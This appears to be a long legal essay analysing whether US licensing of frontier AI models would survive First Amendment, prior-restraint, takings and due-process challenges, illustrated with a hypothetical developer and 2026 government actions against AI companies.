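Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would matter in some cases. Someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, so that publishing them carried a message. A ban on distributing weights might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model. He notes that the government could not ban a video game, even though the game's object code is not protected in itself. He thinks this argument seldom helps developers of open models, because most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. But a license can cover hosted models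 too, and then the claim depends on whether a model's outputs are speech.

As of late October 2026, it was still unclear whether model weights are protected speech, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible for a legislature that wants its law to last. Deadlines and court review would do little harm if Rozenshtein is right, but a law without them could fail completely if judges agreed with Paradis.

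### Whose speech are the outputs?

A chatbot's answers look much more like speech than its weights do. The blog post *LLMs and SCOTUS* treats this as a truism and concludes that almost all regulation of AI is unconstitutional. That goes too far because, as a reader points out in a comment below the post, a rule about safety testing or data storage need not restrict the answers. The reader adds that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, legal scholars whom the post cites as allies, take a much narrower position based on the speech rights of the people who create and use models. This argument does not require a model to have rights of its own.

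In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that a government interferes with a developer's speech when it dictates what the company's model may answer. A developer selects the training data, sets the goals of training and decides what the model should refuse, and Barthold considers these choices as expressive as a newspaper editor's. He is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank, and opposes most current proposals to regulate AI outputs.

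*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, makes the opposing case. Developers build general-purpose models to answer almost anything, including questions on which the developers have no opinion or knowledge. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing. Nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before the user does, whereas a newspaper editor can read an article before printing it.

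Barthold replies that the law does not require a human choice behind each output. But the developer's claim to protection seems much stronger for some outputs than for others. A company that trains its model to discuss abortion in a particular way makes a choice much like an editor's. It does not express anything through the model's ability to break into corporate networks if it discovers that ability during testing. Anthropic trained a classifier to stop Fable 5 from helping with such break-ins, so a rule against the same outputs would hardly have suppressed Anthropic's message.

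Users also have a free-speech claim. Somebody who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper, approves the draft and sends it is speaking, even if the chatbot chose the words. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that people use models as tools for expression, but say the law protects tools less than it protects speech. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. One could reply that a rule withholding every capable model would burden far more speech than the fire ban does, because a great many people now write with AI and few protesters need to burn anything.

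Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein conclude that AI outputs are usually nobody's speech. They do not think the government is therefore free to control those outputs, and they say courts would rightly strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticize the government. If no speaker's rights are at stake, the grounds for striking down such a law must be the rights of the people who use the system or read its answers.

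### The right to receive information

Barthold thinks the strongest argument rests on the reader's rights, because it doesn't require a human speaker. The Supreme Court has held many times that Americans have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court based its decision on the rights of the addressee, Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*.

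Barthold thinks *Smith v. California* (1959) prevents a government from avoiding this rule by regulating the supplier instead of the reader. A Los Angeles ordinance had made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books in their shops, even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing this risk would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. AI companies threatened with punishment might similarly make their models refuse to answer lawful questions.

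The *Peking Review* and the books in Los Angeles had human authors, so applying these cases to text that no person wrote would extend them. Barthold argues, plausibly, that the effect on the reader is what matters. An explanation of how a bill becomes law is equally useful to a voter whether a teacher or a model wrote it, and a government that wanted to keep voters ignorant would have the same reason to suppress it in either case.

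It is harder to show that a right to read answers includes a right to a particular model. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had barred from the country. As Barthold tells it, the Court recognized their right to receive his ideas but not a right for him to come and share them in person. Barthold mentions the case only in a footnote and says it favors neither side. By analogy, users might have a right to read about computer security without having a right to use every model that can explain it.

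The analogy is imperfect because an author can send a book from abroad, but users cannot get a model's answers from abroad if officials keep it off the market. Users could turn to other models, but Fletcher wrote in Bernstein's case that a license is no less a form of censorship when the speaker has other ways to express the idea. Her opinion concerned speakers' rights, though, and Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say that courts often apply a more lenient test when only listeners' rights are at stake.

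A federal trial court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's outputs are protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, took his own life. The judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

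Barthold calls this line curious and describes the judge as one of the first to confront the question. The decision is weak evidence of how other courts will rule. It let the lawsuit continue without finally deciding whether outputs are protected, and the case later settled. One trial judge's opinion also does not bind another. The mother wanted compensation for past harm, so the court had no reason to consider whether a government could require permission before a company offered a chatbot.

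### What a model does and what it says

A license might be lawful even if outputs are speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target ideas or information, but they apply a more lenient test, called intermediate scrutiny, to laws that target a practical effect and restrict speech only incidentally. Under this test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may restrict no more speech than that interest requires. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man had burned his draft card in protest.

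One reason for the difference is the risk of censorship. Officials who are allowed to consider only practical effects have fewer chances to suppress opinions they dislike. A city could misuse its building permits against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but the Supreme Court has said such laws are too blunt to be of much use to a censor. An official who reviews a newspaper before publication can block a single article, such as one that criticizes the mayor.

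Suppose the agency refuses to license Heron, Larkspur's hypothetical model, because it writes working attack code. Larkspur could argue that the code is text and that security researchers publish similar programs to prove a weakness exists. It could add that the judges in Junger's case protected source code even though computers can run it.

The agency could answer that it objects to what the code does, not what it communicates. It would grant the license if Heron wrote similar programs that always failed when run, even though a human reader might learn almost as much from them. It would still refuse the license if Heron broke into networks by sending signals that no person could read.

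*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which Rozenshtein discusses, favors the agency. In that case, a third appeals court agreed that the source code of a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order was aimed at what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally. If a court can stop people from sharing a program that a human wrote, Larkspur will struggle to show that a model's attack code deserves more protection.

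The result could change with the agency's reason for refusing Heron. The last column of the table assumes that outputs are speech.

| Reason for refusing a license | What causes the harm | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Heron breaks into a practice network by itself | Commands that computers carry out, whether or not anyone reads them | Intermediate scrutiny, if the commands count as speech at all |
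| Heron writes working attack code for users | Mostly the code's function, though people can also read it | Probably intermediate scrutiny |
| Heron explains in English how to carry out an attack | A reader who understands the explanation and acts on it | Disputed |
| Heron argues that hacking government computers is justified | Readers whom the argument persuades | Strict scrutiny, which the refusal would almost certainly fail |

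Mythos Preview's simulated takeover of a corporate network belongs in the first row. So does most work by AI agents, because they act on other computers instead of only answering a person.

Instructions in English are harder to classify, since they do nothing until somebody understands them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would let officials refuse a model that designs a new biological weapon when testers ask it to. They regard this as a rule about a dangerous capability, but that capability is giving information to a reader. Barthold regards broad bans on expert advice from AI as restrictions on content, and a court could apply the same reasoning to this rule. Paradis wants strict scrutiny for laws about weights, but he notes that courts have given governments considerable freedom to punish people who spread instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder.

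The agency could still lose under the lenient test. Refusing to license Heron would withhold everything the model might write, including its answers about poetry and politics, while the order in the DVD case stopped one program. If a filter would block nearly all the attack code, a judge could decide that a refusal restricts more speech than necessary. This argument is stronger for hosted access than for open weights, because users can remove the filter from open weights.

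The Sixth Circuit also said in Junger's case that the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce the harm. The agency would find that difficult if attackers could already download an equally capable foreign model. Anthropic made a similar point about Kimi K2.7 when it disputed the danger of Fable 5.

A license that targets a model's function can still be struck down if it is badly designed. All three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel, including the dissenter, agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant to whether the encryption license was a prior restraint. The majority added that even a content-neutral rule may not give officials unlimited discretion over speech. So if outputs are speech, an agency with a good reason to refuse Heron could lose in court because its statute would have let it refuse any model it disliked.

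## When may permission be required before speech?

Even if courts decide that a model is protected speech, the government could still lawfully delay or block some releases, because judges tolerate permit systems much more readily than orders against particular publications.

### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government asked the courts to stop the *Times*, and then the *Washington Post*, which had also obtained the documents. Only 15 days after a judge first ordered the *Times* to stop publishing them, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for both newspapers because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint.

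In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the government that publishing some of the documents would be harmful. He still joined the majority in siding with the newspapers, because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea before he would allow even a temporary order against it. According to Justia, at least five of the nine justices accepted that some restraints on publication could be lawful, but they never agreed on a test.

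Stewart's test conflicts with the usual case for early intervention, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. By that reasoning, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a large enough disaster can justify a burdensome precaution. Stewart's wording requires near certainty, so even a one-in-three chance would not meet his test.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, one judge gave more weight to the size of the possible harm. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources. According to EBSCO, the experts agreed that the science was correct but disagreed about the danger. Government witnesses said the article could help others build a bomb, while the magazine's witnesses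 said scientists already knew what was in it.

Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes him. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he found that the government had met Stewart's test.

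Warren also explained why the Pentagon Papers were different. They covered events at least three years old, and no statute had authorized an order against the *Times*. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, allowed the government to ask a court to stop people from disclosing nuclear-weapon secrets, and Warren considered this the most important difference.

The magazine remained under court order for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that the government dropped the case after newspapers published the information, and that the magazine printed the article in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision.

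Supporters of AI licensing can cite Warren as a judge who restrained speech to prevent irreversible harm. But his decision does not bind other courts, and his order did not keep the information secret. He also knew how destructive a hydrogen bomb was, so he only had to decide how much the article would help someone build one. With a new AI model, the parties would probably also disagree about how much harm it could do.

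The case for restraining a model could be stronger in one respect than the case for restraining Morland's article. His readers would still have needed a weapons industry to use what they learned, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights may be able to use them the same day. A judge who followed Warren might therefore consider the weights more dangerous, if the government had good evidence of what the model could do.

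### Permits and procedural safeguards

Courts have been more willing to uphold permit systems. In 1961 a divided Supreme Court accepted that a city could require exhibitors to submit films to a board of censors, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) it set limits on how such boards could work. Ronald Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the state censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because Maryland's system gave exhibitors too little protection. If the censors refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a court that the film was lawful. He could not show it in the meantime and had no assurance of a quick ruling. In one earlier case, it had taken six months for the courts to finally clear a film.

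The Court required three safeguards:

- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it.
- In court, the censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

A 1971 case about photographs that customs officers had seized as obscene gives some idea of what "promptly" means. The Supreme Court interpreted the customs law as giving officials 14 days to go to court and the trial court 60 days to decide.

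In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Court relaxed these rules for licenses that do not depend on what a speaker says. Dallas required adult bookstores and theaters to get a license, which depended partly on building and health inspections that had no deadline. The Court held that the city could not enforce the licensing requirement against businesses that sold or showed protected material. In the leading opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor still required a decision within a reasonable time and prompt access to a court. But she did not require the city to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof, because Dallas was not judging particular books or films and because she thought a business would have a strong reason to fight for its own license.

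Only two other justices joined that part of O'Connor's opinion. In 2004, however, the Court decided that adult businesses had no right to an unusually fast court ruling if their licenses depended on neutral criteria that left officials no discretion.

The Court required even less in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Campaigners for legal marijuana had challenged a rule requiring a permit for any event of more than 50 people in a Chicago park. The justices unanimously upheld it. Because the rule applied to picnics and soccer games as well as political rallies, the Court held that the *Freedman* safeguards were unnecessary. But the city still needed standards clear enough to guide its officials and to let a court check their decisions.

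Which of these cases applies to a model license depends on what the officials examine. If they refuse to license Heron, Larkspur's hypothetical model, because it can break into a practice network, they are not judging an opinion, so *Thomas* looks relevant. But in *Thomas*, Chicago was controlling only the time and place of an event, and a group refused one date could ask for another. Refusing Heron a license would keep it off the market completely. The Dallas case seems closer, because the city was deciding whether a whole business could operate, not judging any particular book.

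If the agency instead refuses to license Heron because of the English explanations it generates for users, a court would probably apply *Freedman*. Maryland's censors could refuse only films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones, and the procedural safeguards helped courts separate those from lawful films. An explanation of how to attack a network, however, may well be protected, so the agency would need both a fair procedure and a reason for refusal that survives strict scrutiny.

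### Model licenses and secret research

Mark and Scher conclude that a license for releasing models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They want the law to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide for court review and make the government justify each refusal. They also argue that *Thomas* makes these safeguards unnecessary for a content-neutral license. That overstates the ruling, since even the Chicago park permits in that case needed adequate standards and effective court review.

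Mark and Scher expect some safety tests to be content-based, because testers have to read a model's answers to find out whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon. Such tests would have to be narrow to survive strict scrutiny. They suggest basing the tests on the severe risks that OpenAI and Anthropic already describe in their safety policies.

Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train foreign terrorist groups, even in resolving conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. They infer that officials could restrict a model because of a future harm. But the Court stressed that Americans could still speak freely as long as they acted independently of these groups. A developer that publishes weights for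 everyone is not working with terrorists, even if some terrorists download the weights.

Mark and Scher think that a law making AI research secret would be much harder to defend. They model such a law on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. Labeling a paper secret does not by itself stop anyone from printing it, as the Pentagon Papers case showed. Officials would have to ask a court to block publication, and Mark and Scher expect the court to apply Stewart's test.

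In September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. The network attacks of 2026 give the government better evidence about what finished models can do, but little about the danger of any particular research paper. A paper on a better training method could help someone build a dangerous model, but it would also help thousands of people who build harmless ones. The government could rarely show that publishing such a paper would "surely" lead to a disaster.

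Mark did most of this work under Scher's supervision. Scher's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, published a revised version titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. The team calls it a starting point because the subject is outside its expertise. The new summary emphasizes that the Constitution places "significant constraints" on the government, but the main conclusion is still that free-speech protection does not rule out regulation.

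### When does a request become an order?

Officials without a licensing law can still ask a developer to delay a release. They are allowed to persuade, so a request is not a prior restraint merely because the developer agrees to it. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the leading case on requests that do amount to prior restraints. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban the publications, but it thanked one distributor in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the list, and he stopped selling the books.

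The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint without any safeguards. It reasoned that people do not lightly ignore a public official's thinly veiled threat to prosecute them.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to financial regulation. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that the NRA could sue, because an official may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Lower courts had considered four things when deciding whether a request was coercive:

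- the official's words and tone
- the official's power over the company
- whether the company felt threatened
- whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing

But winning on the principle does not guarantee compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 shows some signs of coercion. Officials had recently imposed export controls on Anthropic after failing to persuade it to pause its new models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an official who told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But no public account shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, and a court would want to know what officials said.

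The same problem affects the voluntary review of new models. President Trump's June 2 order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the disclaimer is worthless if officials can severely restrict any model that skips the review. Kessler, who had power over developers, came closer to an open threat when he mentioned to Congress consequences for those that did not follow the process the order set out.

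The government could answer that it was trying to prevent cyberattacks, while Rhode Island and, by the NRA's account, New York were trying to suppress messages they disliked. The difference is important if officials were concerned only about attacks. But even an official with a good reason to hold back speech normally has to follow a lawful procedure, and officials who apply pressure privately avoid the deadlines and explanations that a license would require.

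### Do the two systems meet the requirements?

The table assumes that models are speech and applies Mark and Scher's four safeguards to the hypothetical law that Larkspur had to obey and to American practice in 2026. American practice takes up the last two columns, one for the export order against Anthropic and one for the review framework that the White House completed in August.

| Safeguard | Larkspur's law | Export order of June 12 | Review framework |
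|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Partly met: the targets are measurable, but the agency can add them during training | Failed: nobody published a standard for getting a license | Unknown |
| Deadline | Partly met: 90 days for a decision on release, but none for training | Failed: the order applied "until further notice" | Unknown: reportedly 30 days, but the effect of missing the deadline is unclear |
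| Burden on the government | Failed: the developer must prove that its model is safe enough | Failed: Anthropic had to apply for a license | Unknown |
| Prompt court review | Unknown: Congress would have to provide for it | Failed: the law guaranteed no prompt ruling | Unknown |

The request to OpenAI fails all four, because no known law set a standard or a deadline, required officials to prove anything, or gave OpenAI a way to appeal.

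Larkspur's law could fail in court because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Salvador's plan and the Center for AI Policy's bill also do. The Dallas case might permit this if the tests are content-neutral. Congress could avoid the risk by making officials justify a refusal. This change would have made little difference in Heron's case, because officials had enough evidence to refuse. Government testers got past the first set of safeguards in nine of 3,000 attempts, when the permitted rate was one in 1,000. If the safeguards had met that standard, the chance of nine or more successes would have been only about 0.4%. The change would matter more if the tests were too small to settle the question, because Larkspur could then release the model unless officials found better evidence.

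A judge might also consider 90 days too long. Chicago had at most 28 days to decide on a park permit, and customs officers had 14 days to go to court over a seizure. But testing a frontier model takes longer than looking at a photograph, so Congress would have a reason to allow more time if the agency had to go to court promptly after a refusal.

Clear standards are also difficult because rulemaking is slow, and a standard for dangerous capabilities could be out of date before it took effect. Mark and Scher write that a major new rule normally goes to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, then to the public for 30 to 60 days of comment, and then back to the budget office for up to 90 more. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time spent writing the rule and answering comments. Congress could shorten the process, but only explicitly or by setting a deadline too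 short for the usual review.

Congress probably has to create the licensing requirement. Courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency can decide a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question. They do not think the Defense Production Act provides that authorization, because it lets a president secure supplies for national defense, not keep products off the market.

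The June 12 order cited a statute, but Harvard Law Review calls its legal basis novel and uncertain. Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military-intelligence uses Anthropic's models would enable, so the company could not tell what evidence would address the government's concern. Lawfare explains that an "is-informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the controls appeared in the Federal Register.

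Court review was weak too. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency, although a company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion, a customer, sued eleven days after the order and planned to ask the court to suspend the controls while the case proceeded, but that Anthropic was not a party. The controls ended a week later without a ruling. In the Pentagon Papers case, by contrast, the newspapers themselves fought the government from the start.

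The review framework could turn out to be better, but Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that the administration refused to publish it. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the Commerce Department publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how severe the danger must be, and that Congress then write them into law. The department could publish them without waiting for Congress, but a later administration could withdraw them just as easily.

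## Would licensing take the owner's property?

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer of Heron, spends $1 billion training a more capable model called Osprey. The company has paid for everything that went into the model, broken no law and harmed nobody. Officials forbid the company to sell Osprey or even run it on its own computers. Larkspur can argue that if the public wants protection against something Osprey might do, the public should pay for that protection.

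Smaller owners can make the same complaint. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue that researchers and entrepreneurs should not need a "permission slip" from the government to develop and use AI tools. Both work at the Abundance Institute, which supports state laws against such restrictions.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The clause is easiest to apply when the government becomes the owner. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites it against Senator Bernie Sanders's argument that the public should "reclaim" what AI companies have built from other people's writing, art and code. A license leaves Larkspur the owner of Osprey but limits what it can do with the model. If the limit is severe enough, courts call it a regulatory taking, and the government has to pay.

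Even a successful takings claim would probably not put Osprey on the market, because a company that wins one against the federal government normally gets money while the restriction stays in force. A company that wins a free-speech case, by contrast, can release its model.

### What the owner has and what a license restricts

Licenses for hardware, training and release affect different kinds of property.

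| Property | What a license could stop | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A very large training run | Run smaller jobs, or rent or sell the chips |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Internal use, hosted access, sale or publication | Whatever the license leaves out, often internal use |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Usually nothing directly, though officials may demand to see them | Use them in models that officials allow |
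| Contracts with customers | Supplying the model | Offer another model or a refund |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Running or possessing the copy | Use the computer for something else |

Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas model weights are produced by a mathematical process. Patents cover only some AI inventions. Developers therefore rely mostly on trade secret law, which protects valuable information only while it stays secret.

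A company has a weaker property claim when it is refused a license to publish its weights than when it is refused one to offer hosted access. Publication would destroy the trade secret, so refusing it preserves the company's property and only stops the company from giving it away. Refusing hosted access cuts off the income from it, although the company's speech claim is weaker in that case.

Customers have a weaker claim than developers. Legion, the startup that sued over Fable 5, said it had a contractual right to use the model. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the buyer because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A customer who loses access to a model because officials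 restrict its developer is in a similar position.

Most licensing proposals cover new releases, so a person who already runs an open-weight model at home would keep it. The Center for AI Policy's bill would also require a permit to possess a high-risk model's weights. If the owner couldn't get one, a court might find that they had lost little, because the copy was probably free and the computer has other uses. Somebody who had spent thousands of dollars adapting the model for a business would lose more.

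### Total loss and partial loss

The leading case on total loss is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in 1986 and planned to build houses like the ones next door. Two years later, South Carolina barred him from building any permanent home on them. Lucas accepted that the law might be a legitimate way to protect the coast, but he said it had made his land worthless. A trial judge agreed that the land had lost all its value.

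The Supreme Court held that a state must normally pay when it eliminates all economically beneficial use of land. It need not pay if older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited the use, because the owner never had a right to it. South Carolina could not avoid paying just by describing the houses as harmful, since a legislature can describe almost anything that way. The state's own supreme court then found no older principle that prohibited building on the lots and ordered damages, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992).

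Supporters of licensing therefore cannot defeat a claim like Larkspur's just by calling the release dangerous. But the majority in Lucas's case remarked that owners of personal property, meaning things other than land, should expect more regulation. Because the government has traditionally controlled commerce closely, a new rule "might even render his property economically worthless", at least if the owner could profit only by selling it. Osprey is much closer to this kind of property than to a beach lot.

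If some value remains, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could continue to run the station. Judges since then have considered:

- how much value the owner lost
- whether the rule upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had based its investment
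- the character of the government's action, including how closely it resembles a seizure

These factors have no fixed weights, and the one about expectations is partly circular. As U.S. Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged in Lucas's case, courts ask what owners reasonably expected, but those expectations depend on what courts allow. If Congress could defeat every claim by announcing a rule in advance, the factor would protect nobody. The Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that an owner who acquires land after a restriction takes effect can still challenge it, though the timing may count against the owner.

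### A 90-day hold on Osprey

Suppose the licensing law was already in force when Larkspur started training Osprey. Once Osprey is finished, officials hold it for 90 days while they test it. Larkspur had expected revenue of $600 million in the first three months, $450 million in the next three, then $300 million and $150 million as competitors caught up. Without the hold, the company would collect $1.5 billion and make a profit of $500 million after subtracting the $1 billion it spent on training.

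Competitors keep improving their models during the three-month hold, so it reduces these earnings as well as delaying them. If their progress doesn't slow, Larkspur loses the most profitable quarter, and Osprey loses 40 percent of its value. Larkspur then collects $900 million, which is $100 million less than it spent.

Larkspur would still probably lose a takings case. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in an area that included an existing brickyard. The owner received no compensation, though he said the ban cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. Larkspur also knew before it started that officials might take 90 days, and the rule applied to its competitors too.

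The closest precedent on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Planners stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the lake. The Supreme Court rejected the owners' argument that Lucas's rule should apply because they had lost all use of their land during that time. It held that the *Penn Central* factors should decide such cases, reasoning that land recovers its value when a ban ends and that planners need time to think. It also suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of a ban lasting more than a year.

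Unlike land, a frontier model does not regain the value it loses during a delay. Lucas's land would still have been beachfront after ten years, while Osprey might be obsolete after one. This is Larkspur's best argument that a three-month delay is a serious loss, but the loss is still 40 percent rather than total. A law that let officials restart the 90 days whenever they had another question would be much riskier for the government.

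A permanent ban that is withdrawn early is different from a temporary one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if a rule has taken all use of property, the government still owes compensation for the time the rule was in force, even after withdrawing it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied "until further notice", so it was not clearly either kind. Anthropic could argue that it had already finished its models and had little reason to expect the order, since the Center for American Progress calls this use of export controls unprecedented. But the order lasted only 18 days and did not legally bar sales to Americans, which makes a claim of total loss very hard to sustain.

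### A permanent refusal

Now suppose officials permanently bar Larkspur from offering Osprey to anyone outside the company. Under the Romney bill's definition of deployment, Larkspur could still use the model internally. If that use is worth $100 million, Osprey has lost about 93 percent of its expected value. The owner in *Palazzolo* said that wetlands rules had reduced his land's value by nearly 94 percent. The Supreme Court held that this was not a total loss, because he could still build on part of the land. It sent the case back for a judge to apply the *Penn Central* factors.

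Those factors do not clearly favor either side in Osprey's case. A $1.4 billion loss is severe, and the refusal is permanent. But Larkspur took the risk of being refused a license, and the government refused it for safety reasons, without taking the model for itself. Officials would also argue that a court should count the chips, training methods and staff that Larkspur can use for its next model, as the Court counted the whole station in *Penn Central*. Larkspur's chances would be better if Congress had passed the law after the company finished training, and better still if officials kept Osprey for the government's own use.

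If the law also banned internal use, Osprey's weights would have no lawful use. It is uncertain whether Lucas's rule would then help Larkspur. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which Musser describes, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients in their products. One of the two judges in the majority thought that disclosure completely destroyed the trade secret. The other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land, but still ruled for the companies under *Penn Central*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government physically took part of farmers' raisin crops, but it treated rules about the use of personal property separately.

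A court could also excuse the government from paying. Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property without compensation in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. He raises these exceptions to defend laws that make developers disclose safety information, and he says only litigation can settle how far they extend.

If the government lost such a case, Larkspur could claim $1.4 billion, because compensation usually depends on the property's value rather than what it cost. That is 28 times the $50 million that the Romney bill authorized for its new office. An agency that might have to pay that much could hesitate to refuse even a dangerous model, so Congress would need to decide in advance who pays. Musser recommends a procedure for claiming compensation, such as arbitration, partly because it makes a court less likely to strike down the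 whole law.

### What officials may demand to see

A license can affect trade secrets even when officials approve the model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be private property. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data in order to sell pesticides, and the agency used companies' data when it considered their competitors' products. The Court held that this could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law guaranteed its secrecy. It was not a taking if the law already stated how the agency would use the data, because Monsanto could then decide whether to register on those terms.

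Musser suggests that an AI law could follow this example by not promising permanent secrecy. Other scholars object that the government should not make a company give up its property in exchange for a license. The Court limited *Monsanto* in the raisin case, where the government had called the right to sell raisins a benefit that farmers received in return for part of their crop. The Court replied, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The government would presumably argue that Osprey is dangerous, as pesticides are.

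The nearest AI dispute is about public disclosure. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. In March 2026 a judge declined to block it because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret, and the company appealed. A licensing agency can avoid most of this problem by examining secrets without publishing them, and it would want to keep Osprey's weights private anyway.

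### When officials must hold a hearing

The Constitution also protects property through procedural due process, which requires the government to use a fair procedure before depriving someone of a protected interest. Mark and Scher treat this separately from compensation, which they leave aside.

A company has to show that it is entitled to a license, not just that it hopes to get one. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no right to either, because his contract promised him nothing after the year ended. By the same reasoning, Larkspur would have an interest in a license while it lasted, but not necessarily in another one.

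Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize a property interest in developing a model that does not exist yet, but they warn that a developer who spends money on design before training could have grounds to claim one. They therefore advise Congress to specify the stage at which an entitlement begins, to start the approval process as early as possible, and to let licenses expire unless developers renew them. The revised version of their study, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, includes the renewal requirement in its summary.

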